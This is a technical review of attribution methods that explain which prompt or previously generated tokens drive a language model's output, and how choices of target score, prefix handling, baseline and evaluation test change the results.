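Other combinations are possible, and Nguyen does not present the list as complete. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) scores the prompt tokens separately at each refinement step. At every step it compares the network's activity with the prompt present and with it masked, while keeping the already generated tokens fixed. The scores show how the prompt's influence changes across steps, which a single prompt-to-output attribution cannot show.

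### The self-attribution fallacy

Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a fact that the document does not contain. A developer computes an attribution for the invented word over both the document and the summary so far. Most of the attribution falls on the earlier words of the summary, so the developer concludes that the document had nothing to do with the error. The developer has treated attribution to the model's own earlier tokens as an answer to a question about the prompt, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

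The scores may be accurate, since the preceding words did help predict the invented one, but the developer wanted to know which part of the document, if any, led to the error. Nguyen recommends scoring only the document's words and holding the unfinished summary fixed. The result can help the developer decide whether to change a misleading passage in the document or the way the model chooses its words.

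Holding the summary fixed can also hide the document's influence. For example, a report about Springfield, Massachusetts, might never name the state, and the model's summary might begin "In Springfield, Illinois". Once "Springfield" is in the summary, the model may predict "Illinois" without using the report further. The prompt-conditioned attribution to the report would then be low, although the report is the reason the summary mentions Springfield. To measure this indirect influence, the developer would have to change the report and let the model write a new summary.

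The source of an error is sometimes in the generated prefix. Sarti and colleagues examined a Dutch translation of "The teacher loses her job" in which the model wrote *zijn* ("his") instead of *haar* ("her"). In the attribution for *zijn*, the English word "teacher" scored 0.03, while *leraar*, the masculine word for teacher that the model had already written, scored 0.13. An attribution restricted to the English sentence would have left out *leraar*.

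The division of attribution between prompt and prefix can be the main question. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured it with a form of LRP whose scores add up to a fixed total. When they replaced the model's own prefix with a random sentence in the target language, the source sentence's share of the attribution fell sharply, even if the prefix was only one token long. They connect this with hallucination, in which a translation is fluent but unrelated to the source, so a large share for the prefix is a useful warning here.

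(*Self-attribution* has another meaning in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), where it refers to a model's own statement about which information it relied on. Such a statement is generated text and not a set of attribution scores.)

### How much the choices change the scores

Nguyen measured the effect of these choices on OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many small subnetworks. The model answered 120 questions from the public dataset Natural Questions Open, using at most 16 tokens per answer. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros to explain the logit of each generated token.

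With all earlier tokens eligible, the attribution divided as follows, ignoring signs:

| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Template tokens, which mark the parts of a chat | 36% |
| Generated prefix | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt, the general instructions | 10% |

Much of the template's share went to the token that marks the beginning of the text. Language models often attend to this token although it carries no content. Without the template tokens, the shares would be 45% for the prefix, 39% for the question and 16% for the system prompt. Whether the prompt received most of the attribution therefore depends on whether the template counts as part of the prompt.

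The 29% is also specific to short answers. Voita and colleagues found that the prefix's share grows as a translation gets longer, and *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) reports a similar shift from the original prompt to the generated text. In a summary of several hundred words, the prefix could receive a much larger share, so readers would be more tempted to dismiss the prompt.

Nguyen then changed one element at a time and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens.

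| Comparison | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix eligible against prefix held fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Logit against log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit against probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability against probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Nguyen presents the first row as the effect of making the prefix ineligible, but the experiment also took the prefix off the integration path by setting its baseline to its actual value. That second change is what can reorder the prompt tokens, as in the example with a, b and c. Running the local attribution and then hiding the prefix's scores leaves the local ranking of prompt tokens unchanged. On average, that ranking shares fewer than three of its top five prompt tokens with the prompt-conditioned one.

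These results come from one attribution method and one model. Numerical error may also explain part of the disagreement. Nguyen found that completeness fails on this model by a large and unstable margin, so the scores may not have converged at the number of integration steps used. Comparing rankings from the same contract at different step counts would show how much disagreement to expect from numerical error alone. Without that comparison, the correlations are good evidence that the choices matter, but the size of their effect remains uncertain.

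### Why a different score reorders the tokens

The three scores in the experiment all describe the same generated token. It is not obvious why they should rank the prompt tokens differently, especially the probability and its logarithm, which always rise and fall together. The gradients explain it. Let zk be the logit of vocabulary token k, pk its probability, and c the token to explain. Then

∇log pc = ∇zc − Σk pk ∇zk

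∇pc = pc · ∇log pc.

The second equation multiplies every input's gradient by the same number, pc, so the probability and the log-probability rank the inputs identically at a single point. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) likewise show in *Jacobian Scopes* that two measures of a model's confidence give the same gradient ranking, because their gradients differ only by a factor shared by all tokens.

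Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path, and pc changes along the way. The probability gives little weight to the part of the path where the token is still very unlikely. Suppose two features move together from 0 to 1 and

log p = −6 + 4·min(2·x1, 1) + 1.5·max(2·x2 − 1, 0).

The first feature acts only in the first half of the path, where log p rises from −6 to −2, and the second acts only in the second half, where log p rises from −2 to −0.5.

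| Score to explain | x1 | x2 | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 4 | 1.5 | x1 |
| Probability | 0.13 | 0.47 | x2 |

The first feature makes the token about 55 times as likely, but raises its probability from 0.002 to just 0.135. The second makes it 4.5 times as likely, raising the probability from 0.135 to 0.607. Which feature mattered more depends on whether the analyst compares probabilities by ratio or by difference.

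Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, saw this pattern in an image classifier. Switching from probability to log-probability barely changed the maps from Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at one point, but changed those from a related method that uses gradients along a path.

The logit also differs from the other two scores because it depends only on the chosen token, whereas the probability also depends on the logits of all its competitors. An input that raises every logit equally, as in one of Lee and colleagues' tests, changes the chosen token's logit but no probability. Lerma and Lucas note that two networks with identical probabilities can therefore have very different logit attributions. They generally prefer probabilities, except for methods such as Grad-CAM, whose gradients nearly vanish when the classifier is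 very confident.

This objection applies to Nguyen's shares of attribution, which were computed for the logit. Some of that attribution may have gone to tokens that raised or lowered all the logits equally and so had no effect on which word the model chose. Repeating the measurement with log-probabilities would show whether the prefix's share stays about the same.

### Why this word instead of that one

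A word can be likely for several reasons at once. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". An ordinary attribution method attributes the prediction mostly to "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". This is correct, but it does not explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than another such verb.

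They replaced the output for one token with the difference between the outputs for two:

ordinary: the gradient of q("barking")

contrastive: the gradient of q("barking") − q("crying").

Contrasting with "crying" highlights "dog", and contrasting with "walking" highlights "stop". The word "from" supports all three verbs about equally, so its contribution cancels out.

In the French translation, "black" similarly explains why the model wrote "noir" and not "blanc" (white). "Dog" helps explain why it wrote "noir" and not the feminine "noire", since *chien* is masculine. With a mouse in the prompt, the translation would have been *La souris est noire*. Most of the influence of "dog" passes through the generated word *chien*, so it could disappear if the analyst holds the prefix fixed.

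Contrastive scores are closely related to the log-probability. Because the probabilities add up to 1, we can rewrite its gradient as

∇log pc = Σk pk (∇zc − ∇zk).

This is a probability-weighted average of the contrasts between the chosen token and every token in the vocabulary. Explaining a log-probability therefore means asking why the model chose this token over its likely alternatives in general. Naming one alternative makes the question more precise.

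Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive explanations help people predict a model's choices. Ten graduate students saw the beginning of a sentence and guessed which of two words GPT-2 preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. With a method that erases words, they were right 63.1% of the time, and 64.6% with its contrastive version. Yin and Neubig report the gains from contrast as significant, using a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and word pairs. But the gains are only 1.6 and 1.5 points, and with 800 answers per condition, a simple comparison would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. The task also favoured the contrastive versions, since choosing between two words is itself a contrastive question.

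### What existing methods explain

Nguyen argues that many attribution methods for language models answer different questions, though some of Nguyen's classifications need correcting. Papers often compare these methods as if they answered the same question.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) finds the sentences in a supplied text that led a model to produce a response. It deletes random sets of sentences, recomputes the probability p of the original response each time, and fits a linear model to log(p/(1 − p)). For a long response, p is tiny, so this is almost the log-probability. The method attributes the response only to the supplied text, and keeps the user's query and the response fixed. In one example, deleting 32 random sets was enough to explain a response based on 98 sentences.

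Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. If the model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, that sentence caused the claim without supporting it, and ContextCite is meant to find it. If a user selects one statement from the response, ContextCite holds fixed everything the model wrote before it. The Springfield problem then occurs again, because the method does not count influence that reached the statement through that earlier text.

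Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, designed their method, CAGE, to include this influence. They criticise the usual procedure, which computes an attribution for each generated token, sets the prefix's scores to zero and adds up the rest. CAGE instead passes the prefix's share back to whatever produced the prefix. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the others so that the scores for each generated token add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence is

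A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …,

where A contains the direct influence, A² the influence through one intermediate token, and so on.

Suppose *noir* receives 0.4 from "black" and 0.6 from *chien*, and *chien* receives everything from "dog". The usual procedure gives "black" 0.4 and "dog" nothing. CAGE gives "black" 0.4 and "dog" 0.6, so "dog" now ranks higher. Nguyen classifies CAGE as a method in which the prefix is eligible, but CAGE reports scores only for prompt tokens. It passes the prefix's score on to those tokens, a case that Nguyen's three settings do not cover.

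CAGE suits a developer who wants to trace an answer through a chain of reasoning. In one of Walker and Ewetz's examples, the answer to a mathematics question depends on facts that the model used in earlier steps. CAGE credits every relevant sentence of the question, while the usual procedure misses two of them.

However, multiplying scores along a path only approximates cause and effect. Changing "dog" to "cat" would change *chien* to *chat* but leave "noir" unchanged, so 0.6 probably overstates the influence of "dog" on the colour. Because the scores always add up to 1, CAGE also cannot show that the prompt as a whole had little influence. ContextCite can give every sentence a score near zero, which is what we would want if the model had answered from memory.

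In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) explain the next token by attributing it to any of the earlier tokens. They criticise gradients for missing the effect of saturated features, so HETA combines the curvature of the target token's log-probability with the change in the model's whole distribution when an input token is masked. This criticism concerns how to answer the local question. They also object that ContextCite does not explain individual next tokens, but ContextCite was built to answer a different question.

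HETA also mixes two scores from Nguyen's list, one for the target token's probability and one for the whole distribution. The distribution can change a lot while the target token's probability stays the same. HETA's scores are never negative, so they cannot show whether a token made the target more or less likely. Liu and colleagues instead offer separate attributions for one token's logit, the whole distribution and the model's confidence.

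The software libraries Inseq and Captum can each answer more than one explanatory question. Nguyen says that both typically explain the next token, with the prefix eligible for attribution. Inseq users can choose among several scores, including contrastive ones, and can include or exclude the prefix in encoder-decoder models. Miglani and colleagues describe Captum's functions for language models as scoring parts of the prompt and, by default, explaining a whole output sequence, which is closer to the span-level setting.

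| Method | What it explains | What can receive a score | Role of the generated prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | a response or a chosen statement | parts of the supplied text | held fixed |
| CAGE | any generated tokens | prompt tokens | passes influence back to the prompt |
| HETA | the next token, and the whole distribution | all earlier tokens | eligible |
| Yin and Neubig | one next token against another | all earlier tokens | eligible |
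| Captum | usually an output sequence | chosen parts of the prompt | held fixed |
| Inseq | the user's choice | the user's choice | eligible or excluded |

### Which choices are new

Most of the five elements also apply to classifiers, where the analyst chooses the score, the class to explain and the features. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) explained why an image classifier chose one class rather than another before Yin and Neubig applied the idea to language models. The analyst of a classifier also has to decide what to hold fixed, as in the choice between intervening on features and conditioning on them.

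Generated text adds a difficulty because each word the model produces becomes an input for later words. A prompt token can therefore affect a later word directly or by changing the words in between. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) separated these two effects for hints placed in a prompt. Part of a hint's effect on the final answer passed through the model's written reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. An attribution that holds the reasoning fixed would leave that part out.

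An analyst who removes part of a prompt must choose between re-scoring the model's original output and generating a new one. Re-scoring gives a probability directly. With a new output, the analyst must first convert the text to a number, for instance by measuring how similar it is to the original. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call functions that do this "scalarizers" and compare several. If the model chooses its words at random, the analyst also needs many new outputs to separate the effect of the removal from chance.

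Nguyen's list omits the baseline, which is whatever replaces a feature that the method removes. This choice matters as much for generated text as it does for classifiers. Nguyen's experiments use zeros, ContextCite deletes the sentence, and one of Miglani and colleagues' examples replaces "Palm Coast" with "Seattle". Using "Seattle" as the baseline explains why the model's answer suits Palm Coast better than Seattle, and gives no credit to anything the two cities have in common. Two analysts could agree on all five elements of Nguyen's contract and still rank the tokens differently because they used different baselines, so adding the baseline as a sixth element would make the contract more complete.

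## Testing attributions of generated text

What the scores are specified to explain also determines how to test them. Nguyen proposes that the test in every setting should change only the eligible features, hold the rest fixed, and measure the same quantity that was attributed. Suppose the scores explain the log-probability of "noir" in terms of the prompt, with "Le chien est" held fixed. The test removes prompt tokens, leaves "Le chien est" in place, and records the log-probability of "noir". Deleting "chien" would test a different attribution.

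Attribution scores can look useless when a test measures something other than what they were designed to measure. *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) studied diffusion language models that produce a rationale along with an answer, and scored the rationale's tokens in two ways. One score measures how much less likely each rationale token becomes when the answer is masked. The other measures how much each rationale token affects the answer. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.115. When the researchers reset the top-ranked tokens to repair the model's answers, the second ranking beat random selections of the same size by 17 to 18 percentage points, while the first did not beat them. The test covered only 50 items and two models, but the result makes sense because the repair depends on which tokens influence the answer.

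### Re-scoring the old text or generating a new one

A tester can remove part of a prompt and then either re-score the original output or generate a new one. These two tests can rank the same prompt sentences in opposite orders. Suppose a prompt contains an instruction to answer in a full sentence and a memo saying that a meeting is on Thursday. The probabilities below are invented.

| Sentence removed | Probability of the original answer | New answer |
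|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | "The meeting is on Thursday." |
| the instruction | 0.01 | "Thursday." |
| the memo | 0.10 | "The meeting is on Friday." |

Re-scoring identifies which part of the input led to this wording. It ranks the instruction first, because removing it lowers the original answer's log-probability by 3.9, compared with 1.6 for the memo. Comparing the meaning of the new answers identifies which part led the model to name this day, and it ranks the memo first, because only removing the memo changes the day.

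Nguyen's rule is to re-score a text when the attribution explains its probability. Regeneration suits an attribution that explains a property of whatever the model writes, such as the day it names. Regeneration also captures influence that passes through earlier words, as in the Springfield example, but it can miss a real effect. If removing a sentence lowers the probability of an answer from 0.9 to 0.6, a model that always picks the most likely answer will still give that answer. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports both the drop in the original response's log-probability and the similarity between the original and a regenerated response.

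Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, show how much this choice affects a comparison of methods. They gave language models a list of biographical facts, one per sentence, and asked for a biography. Each attribution method then selected the facts behind one sentence of the result. The researchers measured how well that sentence survived when the model saw only the selected facts, and subtracted how well it survived without them. They measured survival in three ways:

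- Entailment: a separate model judges whether the new biography implies the original sentence.
- Cosine similarity: the original sentence is compared with the closest sentence in the new biography.
- Log-likelihood: the original sentence is re-scored.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where a larger gap is better:

| Method | Entailment | Cosine similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
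| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| LIME, using only the generated text | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked for scores | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| ESCI, the paper's method | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Llama, asked about its own output | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

String matching selects prompt facts that share words with the output, without using the model. Of the eight methods compared, it ranked sixth on entailment, second on cosine similarity and first on log-likelihood. Biographies often repeat the wording of the facts, so the exact words remain likely when the matching facts are kept. The comparison also mixes the quality of a selection with its size, because each method keeps every sentence with a positive score, and a method that kept the whole prompt would do very well.

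For Gemma-2-9B, the model's explanation of its own output ranked first on entailment and sixth on cosine similarity. But all 16 of the Gemma log-likelihood values, two for each method, differ from the Llama values by a whole number of hundredths, although the paper reports three decimals. Separate measurements would almost never produce this pattern, so the Gemma results need checking and do little to confirm the Llama results.

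Rezaee and colleagues prefer entailment because they consider likelihood tests circular, since these favour methods that compute likelihoods themselves. This objection conflicts with Nguyen's rule that the test must use the attributed score. It also doesn't explain the results in the table, where none of the methods uses likelihoods. LIME fitted to log-likelihoods did better on entailment (0.149) than the version that uses only the generated text (0.131).

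The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate choosing which quantity matters from checking whether a method estimated it well. A likelihood test cannot show that likelihood was the right choice, but once a quantity has been chosen, measuring it is the proper way to check the method's estimates. Circularity becomes a problem when a method passes by construction. For instance, a method that scores each sentence by the drop in log-likelihood when that sentence is removed will predict those drops perfectly. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about using completeness as a metric, since methods that guarantee completeness pass trivially.

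### When completeness fails and the ranking still works

Nguyen found a case where Integrated Gradients does well on one common criterion and poorly on another. The model was again OLMoE-1B-7B. For each token, its router scores small subnetworks called experts, picks the highest-scoring ones, and combines their outputs using weights based on the same scores.

The router may pick different experts at different points on the path from the baseline to the input. Where one expert replaces another, the two have equal router scores but generally different outputs, so the model's output jumps. A gradient measures the slope on either side of the jump but not the jump itself.

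Suppose expert A handles inputs z below 0.5 and outputs z, while expert B handles the rest and outputs z + 1. From a baseline of 0 to an input of 1, the output rises from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on both sides of the switch, so Integrated Gradients gives a score of 1 and misses half the change, however many steps it uses. If the analyst uses expert B along the whole path, the output rises from 1 to 2, and the score of 1 accounts for the whole increase.

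For 60 questions, Nguyen measured the missing or surplus amount as a percentage of the actual change in output. When the router could select different experts at each step, the median error was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. Nguyen then fixed the experts to those selected for the real input but let their weights vary. This gave a median error of 37% at 50 steps and 17% at 200, and at 200 steps the error was lower on 57 of the 60 questions. The same program satisfied completeness to within 0.001% on a linear model, so a programming error is an unlikely cause. Pilot tests on two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, also gave large, unstable errors. Fixing the experts changed these errors substantially but did not make them consistently low.

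Fixing the experts also changes what the scores explain. In the example with A and B, switching experts contributed one unit of output, and the scores no longer include that unit when B handles the whole path. Leaving it out is reasonable for someone who wants to know how the chosen experts used the prompt, but it would mislead someone who wants to know why the model chose them.

Steerling-8B, a diffusion model, behaved differently. It fixes the order in which it fills in words during generation, and the attribution replays that order. Its error fell from 26% at 128 steps to 18% at 256, and a version trained to follow instructions reached 13% at 2,048. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two models also differ in size, architecture and training data.

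The scores on OLMoE are poor by the completeness criterion. But in removal tests that followed Nguyen's rule, the rankings beat random orders on 91% of the generated tokens for deletion and 78% for insertion. The completeness error correlated with success at −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion, so tokens with larger errors did only slightly worse.

These results are compatible because completeness concerns the sum of the scores, while the removal tests use only their order. Doubling every score would break completeness without changing the ranking. Adding the missing amount to an arbitrary token would restore completeness but could make the ranking worse. A 47% error matters to a user who needs to say that a token accounts for 0.3 units of the output, but it may not matter to one who only wants to know which tokens to examine first.

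However, a random order is easy to beat. Much of the attribution in Nguyen's experiments went to the token that marks the beginning of the text, and disturbing that token may damage the model's output whatever the question is. Restricting the tests to the words of the question would show how well the method ranks the tokens that people care about.

Nguyen also points out that, without completeness, Integrated Gradients on this model falls outside the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. But its scores still don't support the inferences the theorem rules out. The line, the peak and the plateau all score 1, although near the input the line rises, the peak falls and the plateau stays flat. If we add a jump of one unit at z = 0.25 to each function, the output changes by 2, so completeness fails. The slopes are the same as before, so all three functions still score 1. Neither these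 scores nor success on deletion reveals how a function behaves near the input.

### Masking and the model's training

A removal test on text can delete a word or replace it with another word or a special mask token. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that masking is a valid test only for a model trained on masked inputs. They consider an attribution faithful only if its scores predict the effects of an intervention ("agreement") and the intervention puts the model in a state that its training covered ("validity").

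Masked diffusion models meet the second requirement because they are trained to fill in masked words. A model trained only to predict the next word has never learned that a mask, a padding token or a row of zeros means "no information here". Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B, so they are arguing for their own design. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) takes the opposite view and replaces words such as "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token, on the grounds that this avoids unfamiliar inputs.

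An experiment on GPT-2, which was trained to predict the next word, supports Madsen and colleagues. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20% of words that a method ranked highest, deleted or masked the rest, and measured how much of the prediction survived. A method's win rate is how often its words preserved more of the prediction than a random set of the same size. With deletion, attention weights had a win rate of 59.8% and the gradient 52.8%. Masking reversed the order, with attention at 12.9% and the gradient at 22.0%. Rates this far below 50% don't necessarily mean that the rankings were worse than random. Ties count as losses, so every method would get a low rate if masking left the model with much the same output whichever words remained.

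Training on masks does not solve the problem of redundancy, since masking one of two prompt sentences that state the same fact still changes the output little. Madsen and colleagues also use the mask as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. Training on masked text covers the two ends of the path from mask to word, but not the inputs in between, which blend the numerical representations of the mask and the word. Their description of the path as passing through states the model was trained on is therefore true only of its ends.

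Deleting a whole sentence or a retrieved document raises less concern than deleting individual words, because what remains is usually ordinary text. Deleting most of the words in a sentence leaves fragments, so the choice of replacement matters. Basu and Chakraborty compared deleting words with substituting words from other examples, on seven language models used as classifiers. For Llama-3.2 on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention's win rate was 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with substitution, while the gradient's was nearly the same with both (83.7% and 83.4%). For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, attention scored about 77% with both.

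Even the wording of the prompt changed which method scored higher. On short film reviews, GPT-2's attention weights scored 10.7 points higher than the gradient with a standard prompt and 11.8 points lower with a minimal one. These attributions explain a model that could barely do the task, since GPT-2 classified only 52% of the reviews correctly with the standard prompt and 59% with the minimal one.

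The random sets are the most useful part of this design. In a related test on written reasoning, removing the steps ranked as important from one model's answers gave a high raw score of 0.95, but it beat removing random steps only 19% of the time because removing almost anything damaged the output. In the main deletion experiments, the top-ranked words did worse than random ones in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method, and 14 of the 18 involved the gradient. Six of the 18 were within three points of 50%, too close to call worse than random with confidence.

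### Methods that agree with each other but not with the model

When there is no agreed test for attributions, agreement among several methods can be misleading, as Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder to turn the internal activity of GPT-2 Small into a list of features, and trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from 116 of those features whether a film review was positive. They then used three attribution methods to score the features by their contribution to the probe's output.

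To measure a feature's actual effect, the researchers increased its activity inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus that of "awful". The rankings from the three methods had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. Their correlations with the measured effects were much lower:

| Method | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
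| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the first two correlations with size were statistically significant. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that the methods have found the features that matter.

That conclusion is sound, but the experiment cannot show whether the methods are at fault, because the scores explain the probe while the test measures GPT-2's output. The researchers chose this mismatch because they wanted to learn about the language model. But it breaks Nguyen's rule, and scores that explained the probe perfectly would still fail the test if the probe used the features differently from GPT-2. Measuring the probe's output during the same interventions would distinguish faulty methods from a difference between the probe and GPT-2.

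The results for direction have a simpler explanation in a second experiment, which used a linear probe, because averaging signed SHAP scores over many sentences removed the information about direction. A feature's average score is its weight in the probe times the difference between its average activity in the test sentences and in the background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same dataset, so the difference is mostly chance, and so is the sign of the score. The average scores had a correlation of −0.05 with the direction of the effects, compared with 0.41 for the probe's weights alone.

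Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, SHAP separated the features whose activity had changed from other features with an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the AUROC was only 0.52. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. A low score for the edited sentence may also be correct for a feature that the deleted word had switched on, because that feature is now off and contributes little.

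### Comparisons on retrieved documents

Many recent comparisons concern models that answer from supplied documents, mostly small open models well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. Some method rankings hold across models, datasets and metrics. Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE against the usual procedure, which ignores the prefix's scores. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons, which covered Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, five underlying attribution methods, two datasets and two metrics. But the two metrics are similar, since both remove prompt tokens and measure the probability of the original output.

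The passages in a benchmark can matter as much as its metric. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether various measures could tell passages containing an answer from distractors. Similarity between question and passage separated them almost perfectly when the distractors came from unrelated queries, but did no better than chance when they were on the same topic and contained no answer. Leave-one-out, which removes a passage and re-scores the original response, dropped by only 0.01 with the harder distractors, on a scale where chance is 0.5. The easier benchmark alone would therefore have ranked similarity too high. Even the harder one rewards measures for finding passages that contain the answer, though the model may not have used those passages.

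Leave-one-out did much worse at identifying where a claim came from. *Cited but Unused* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.67 for this method across six models. ContextCite scored 0.51 on one of those models, no better than chance. The paper's explanation is that deleting a passage measures how much it raises a claim's likelihood, and a passage can raise the likelihood without being the claim's origin.

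A passage can support a model's answer but have little effect on it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, describe a passage stating that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library. If the model learned this in training, removing the passage barely changes its answer, so the passage scores near zero. They count this as an error because the passage supports the answer. It is an error for someone collecting evidence to verify the answer, but correct for someone asking whether the passage changed it. A low score alone doesn't show whether the model had already learned the fact or the passage is irrelevant, but asking the model the question without any documents often does.

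Trinh and colleagues therefore judge methods by whether new answers are correct, using a model that has not been trained on the facts in question. They compare its accuracy with no context, with the full context, with only the top k passages, and with those passages removed. The final score is high if the top passages are both enough to answer correctly and hard to do without. On Llama 3 8B, the best of four methods changed with k:

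| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| AttriBoT | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| ContextCite | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

TokenShapley ranked last each time, but the order of the other three is fragile. Nearly all the figures behind their scores are multiples of one eighth, as they would be if the documents had raised accuracy by eight points and the researchers had rounded accuracy to whole points. A one-point change in accuracy would then move one of those figures by 0.125, and the gap between first and second place at k = 3 is 0.03.
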